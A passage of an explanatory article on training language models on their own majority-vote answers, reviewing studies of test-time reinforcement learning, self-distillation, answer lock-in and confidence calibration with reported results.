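| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains on mathematics are large. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one test set also improved its accuracy on the others, so it hadn't only memorised answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy rose almost as fast as when Zuo and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers.

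Training a model on its own majority answers takes more computation than voting if the only goal is to answer the test questions. On AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, training ran for 80 passes with 64 solutions per question in each pass. That is 5,120 solutions per question, compared with 64 for an ordinary vote. Training is worthwhile if the improvement carries over to many new questions, or if the trained model becomes better than the vote.

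### Can the student beat the vote?

In the three-question example, a student trained on fixed majority answers can't score above 67%. Zuo and colleagues found that their models did exceed the corresponding limit. After they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, its single-sample accuracy was more than 20 points higher than that of a 16-sample vote by the starting model. The 7B model also beat its starting model's 64-sample vote on every benchmark they tested. They attribute this to repeating the vote during training, since the majority answers become more accurate as the model improves and later rounds therefore have better labels.

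They also explain that training can succeed when many labels are wrong because a wrong label can still produce mostly correct rewards. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the 7B model's majority answer was correct for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose 10 of 64 solutions give the same wrong answer, 6 give the correct answer, and 48 give various other wrong answers. The label is wrong, but the 48 solutions still correctly get a reward of 0, so 75% of the rewards are correct.

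This figure overstates the quality of the training signal. In the example, all ten rewarded solutions are wrong, and the update makes the six correct solutions less probable. If the model later solves this question, the improvement must come mainly from what it learned on other questions.

Some of the early gain may also come from learning to finish solutions. The 1.5B model began with 25.9% accuracy on the easiest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale and 36.3% on the middle level, which suggests that difficulty was not the main obstacle. Its solutions to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and accuracy was 71.2%. Many of the original solutions had probably run on without giving a usable answer, and a majority vote among such solutions is easy for the trained model to beat. However, format can't easily explain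 all the results, since a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 that had already received extensive reasoning training improved from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024.

A later test with a stronger starting vote gave a different result. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 83 AMC questions. TTRL raised its single-sample accuracy from 66.0% to 70.3%, about a quarter of the gain from a 32-sample vote by the starting model, which reached 83.1%. Fine-tuning on majority solutions, as Huang and colleagues had done, raised single-sample accuracy only to 66.5%.

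Wrong labels only partly explain this shortfall. Training for longer with the same algorithm on the correct answers reached 79.6%, also below the vote. The evidence suggests that a student can exceed its starting vote, particularly when that vote is poor, but often doesn't.

### How a wrong answer locks in

An average score can hide gains on some questions and losses on others. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) followed individual questions through TTRL with three models. It classified 44.5% as solvable throughout, 21.6% as degraded and only 0.7% as newly learned.

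On MATH-500, 53.8% of questions degraded for Llama-3.2-3B, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's overall accuracy still rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If all its degraded questions had ended with no correct answers, its accuracy at that point could not have been above 46.2%, so many of them probably had smaller losses. The reported 31-to-1 ratio of degraded to learned questions therefore doesn't mean that 31 answers turned wrong for each one that turned right.

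The pattern over time is clearer evidence of harm. Among the MATH-500 questions that Llama got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won nearly 58% of the votes early in training and almost none in the final third. Lin and colleagues call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the extinction window. Once a wrong answer has taken over, the model rarely samples the correct one, so later votes can rarely reward it.

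Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derived the probability that a particular answer takes over. Suppose two answers lead the others, and the first has a slightly higher logit than the second. Each training step samples a small group of answers. By chance, the second answer may win a few of the early votes, and every win raises its probability of winning the next. If each answer had its own independent logit, then for small steps and a small starting gap:

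P(second answer takes over) ≈ P(Y > gap / (σ√η))

Y is a standard normal variable, η is the step size, and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one simulated case, the second answer won 30% of the runs. By this formula, a step size four times smaller would reduce that to about 15%. Smaller steps make training follow the starting vote more closely, which helps when the vote is right and hurts when it is wrong.

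In a real network, the answers share weights, so lowering an unpopular answer's probability can also lower a leading answer's. Hwang and colleagues measured these connections before training and used them to predict which answer would win. Their predictions were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. They trained on multiple-choice questions that the models answered with a single token, so the formula may not describe long solutions as well. They counted an answer as the winner when its probability reached 0.95. When they continued training on 1,792 questions that had reached this point, no other answer overtook the winner.

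Lin and colleagues slowed this process in three ways. They reduced the rewards while the majority answer was still changing, gave small rewards to common minority answers, and skipped some updates on questions where one answer had become dominant after competing with others. This cut Llama's share of degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 24.1% with TTRL to 29.2% for Llama, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

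Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, gave every sufficiently common answer a reward that increased with its share of the samples and with the model's certainty while writing it. Less frequent answers could earn a bonus if the model had been certain. Compared with TTRL, this raised average accuracy on five benchmarks by 2.6 points for one model and 2.0 for another. Wang and colleagues instead updated the model more cautiously when the vote share was low. Their method addresses votes that might change with another set of samples, but they acknowledge that it can't identify a wrong answer that most samples agree on.

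### A case where agreement rose and accuracy fell

Training on majority answers can also make a model worse overall. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, studied models that answer questions about charts. A program drew each chart in eight styles from the same data, varying details such as the plotting library, colours and fonts. The correct answer was therefore the same for all eight versions, so any disagreement among the answers came from the model.

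Before any training, voting over eight versions of a chart raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 64.4% with one version to 70.1%. Taking eight samples for one version gave no improvement, so changing the image seems to have produced more useful variation than repeated sampling.

The researchers then fine-tuned this model on its own majority answers for bar, line and scatter charts, and tested it on those types as well as on pie charts and charts with logarithmic axes. On the new chart types, the model's answers agreed with each other more in all five runs, but the accuracy of the majority vote fell by 10.4 to 27.2 points. Accuracy also fell on the chart types used for training, by 3.6 to 21.2 points. On scatter charts, for example, the majority answer had often been wrong before training, and training made the model give that answer more consistently.

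Their analysis shows when agreement is good evidence of correctness. Let P(correct) be the probability of the correct answer and β that of the most common wrong answer. The ratio

L = (1 − P(correct)) / β

measures how widely the errors are spread. If L is at least 2 on every question, no wrong answer can have a probability above one half, so a true vote share above one half guarantees that the majority is correct. In general the threshold is 1/L. For question 3 in the earlier example, L is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and the threshold is 0.71. After the student has copied the vote, β is 1, L is 1, and no vote share is high enough to guarantee anything. On questions where the models' majority answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50.

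Other researchers had reported gains on nine benchmarks from similar training with natural images. Khanbayov and Kurban did not try to reproduce that work, and their own experiment used one model and one set of training options on artificial charts. The size of the loss also varied a lot between runs, so the result is better evidence that this kind of training can fail than of how often it does.

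### Soft labels from a majority solution

TTRL assigns a single number as the reward for a solution of several thousand tokens. CANON, a method from Gkountouras and colleagues, returns to soft labels and gives the student a target at every token.

The model writes 32 solutions to each question. From the solutions that reach the majority answer, the researchers pick the one with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, receives the question and this solution as a reference, and predicts the next token at every position in all 32 solutions. The student receives the question without the reference and learns to match these predictions. Even solutions with minority answers are useful, because the teacher's predictions show how to continue from each point in them.

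On AMC, this raised single-sample accuracy from 66.0% to 76.5%, closing about 60% of the gap to the majority vote's accuracy. It took 1.2 hours on a GPU, compared with 8.1 for TTRL. Fine-tuning directly on the same chosen solutions reached only 67.4%. When the teacher saw only the majority answer, the student reached 69.5%, so most of the improvement came from the reasoning in the reference solution.

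The table shows whether the student gained anything beyond greater consistency. Each model trained on the questions in the test set, without their answers.

| | One sample | Vote of 32 | At least one correct in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC | 66.0% → 76.5% | 83.1% → 85.5% | 85.5% → 90.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5% → 44.6% | 56.7% → 60.0% | 56.7% → 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 30.1% → 35.8% | 43.3% → 46.7% | 46.7% → 63.3% |
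| GPQA | 43.9% → 54.6% | 62.1% → 64.7% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| MATH-500 | 89.3% → 91.2% | 95.4% → 95.2% | 97.2% → 96.8% |

A student that copied the vote perfectly would have left the second column unchanged and lowered the third to match it. Instead, the third column rose on three test sets and stayed close to its old level on the other two, so the student had not just concentrated on answers that were already common.

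The improvements in the vote are small, at two questions on AMC and one on each AIME set. The five additional AIME 2025 questions with at least one correct answer are more convincing. However, each solution was limited to 4,608 tokens, so the student may have gained some of these questions by learning to finish sooner where the starting model ran out of room. That would still be useful, but it would not show that the student had learned new mathematics.

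The change in accuracy also depended on the vote before training. Gkountouras and colleagues combined 1,493 results for individual questions from three models. Where the majority answer was correct, single-sample accuracy rose by 21.5 points if the vote share was below one half and by 4.3 points if it was higher. Where the majority answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 2.6 points if the share was below one half and fell by 3.0 points if it was higher. Only 41 results were in that last group, but the group could be much larger on harder questions or with weaker models.

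The starting model's majority vote was more accurate than one sample from the student on all five test sets and would have needed the same 32 solutions, so one could have used the vote to answer the training questions. Training is therefore useful only if it helps on new questions. A student trained only on AMC improved from 32.5% to 39.5% on AIME 2024 and from 43.9% to 48.9% on GPQA. TTRL reached 36.7% and 45.0% on the same two tests.

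Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Consensus and Disagreement*, tested a related method on new questions. They trained on one collection of mathematics problems and measured average accuracy on five competitions. Qwen3-4B averaged 52.0% before training, 52.7% after TTRL, 53.7% after training with a teacher that saw a majority solution, and 54.6% when they also discouraged the student from making minority solutions more probable. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 29.7%, 31.4%, 34.4% and 36.1%.

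This last step seems to conflict with the work of Lin and Du and their colleagues, who improved TTRL by protecting minority answers. A minority answer may be a mistake, or it may be correct when most samples are wrong, and voting can't distinguish the two cases. For this reason, Guo and colleagues used only a weak penalty. Which approach works better probably depends on how often the model's majority answer is right.

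### Vote share as a confidence signal

Before any training, the vote share can be a good sign of whether an answer is correct. In the chart experiment, agreement across the eight versions separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC between 86% and 91% for three models. For two of them, agreement did this better than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, and for the third there was no clear difference.

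Training a model to give its own majority answer works much less well on questions that are very hard for the model. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) took 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The average can rise even when most questions get worse, because the gains on a smaller number of questions can be large. When another answer is more common than the correct one, as on question 3, voting turns a 30% chance of a correct answer into almost none.

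The majority answer was correct only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, even on the questions with the highest vote shares. Llama did worse on these questions than on those with the lowest shares. Bahuguna also tried voting with all 64 samples only when the first eight disagreed, which saved some computation but didn't improve accuracy.

Training on majority answers pushes vote shares up, whether or not the answers are correct. With CANON on AMC, the average share rose from 0.68 to 0.81, well short of the 1 in the idealised example. The vote's accuracy rose only from 83.1% to 85.5%, so training brought the average share closer to the accuracy. On a test where the average share is already higher than the vote's accuracy, training would move the two further apart.

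A high average share is also less useful if the share no longer differs between right and wrong answers. In the chart experiment, the AUROC of agreement fell by 1.4 to 12.4 points in all five runs on the chart types used for training. It rose by 0.9 to 10.0 points on the new types, where the model had become less accurate. Since the change can go either way, anyone who relied on agreement before training would have to test it again afterwards.

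### Teaching the model to state its confidence

A student could keep the information in the votes by learning to report it as a percentage alongside a single answer, instead of producing many varied samples. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried this with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on general knowledge questions. The original model's stated confidence was nearly useless for separating correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 55.4%, and was close to the maximum on 97.7% of questions.

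Cacioli sampled ten answers from the model for each of 2,000 questions and used the number of correct answers to set a confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli then trained the model on its most common answer followed by this percentage. Unlike vote shares, these targets require knowing the correct answers. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the vote share is 100% but the target is 5%.

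Cacioli registered the plan publicly before collecting the evaluation data. The plan was to train only on questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. The experiment failed, with AUROC falling to 50.9%, practically chance, and accuracy dropping from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with low targets. Most of the remaining targets were 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating 95%.

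In a second experiment, outside the registered plan, Cacioli trained on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC on new questions rose to 77.4%. A control model trained with the same percentages assigned to random questions scored 50.1%, so the main model had learned something about which answers were likely to be right. The entropy of the first predicted token, which needs no extra training, scored 70.1%.

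The count of correct samples had an AUROC of 99.9%, and Cacioli concludes that the student recovered about 77.5% of this signal. That figure is the student's AUROC divided by the count's, which ignores that a random signal scores 50%. The student's retained fraction, measured from the original model's AUROC of 55.4%, is 0.49. The 99.9% is also an unfair standard, because a count of correct answers almost inevitably predicts correctness. The real vote share would probably have scored lower.

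In practice, the student gave only two levels of confidence. It gave 5% on 494 questions, of which it got 22.3% right, and 95% on 498, of which it got 77.1% right, for a calibration error of about 18%. This was partly due to the training targets, since 85% of the training questions had either zero or ten correct samples. A model trained on more questions between those extremes might learn a finer scale.

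Accuracy fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as far as in the first experiment. That experiment had excluded wrong answers, so training on them is unlikely to be the cause. On a separate multiple-choice test, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the model had also started to answer in a different format, and the scoring program could not read most of the control model's answers. It would take another experiment to find out whether the model had become better at choosing answers.

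The original model's internal activations already contained much of the information missing from its output. A simple classifier used them to predict whether the model's answers were correct, with an AUROC of 80.5%. This was better than the trained model's stated confidence and left the original answers unchanged, but it requires access to the activations, which users of a commercial model usually don't have. Cacioli suggests training a model to repeat its original answer exactly and add only a confidence percentage, which would show whether it can learn to report confidence without losing accuracy. Using the vote share as the target would also remove the need for known correct answers in training, but the model would then learn to report high confidence whenever its samples agree on a mistake.
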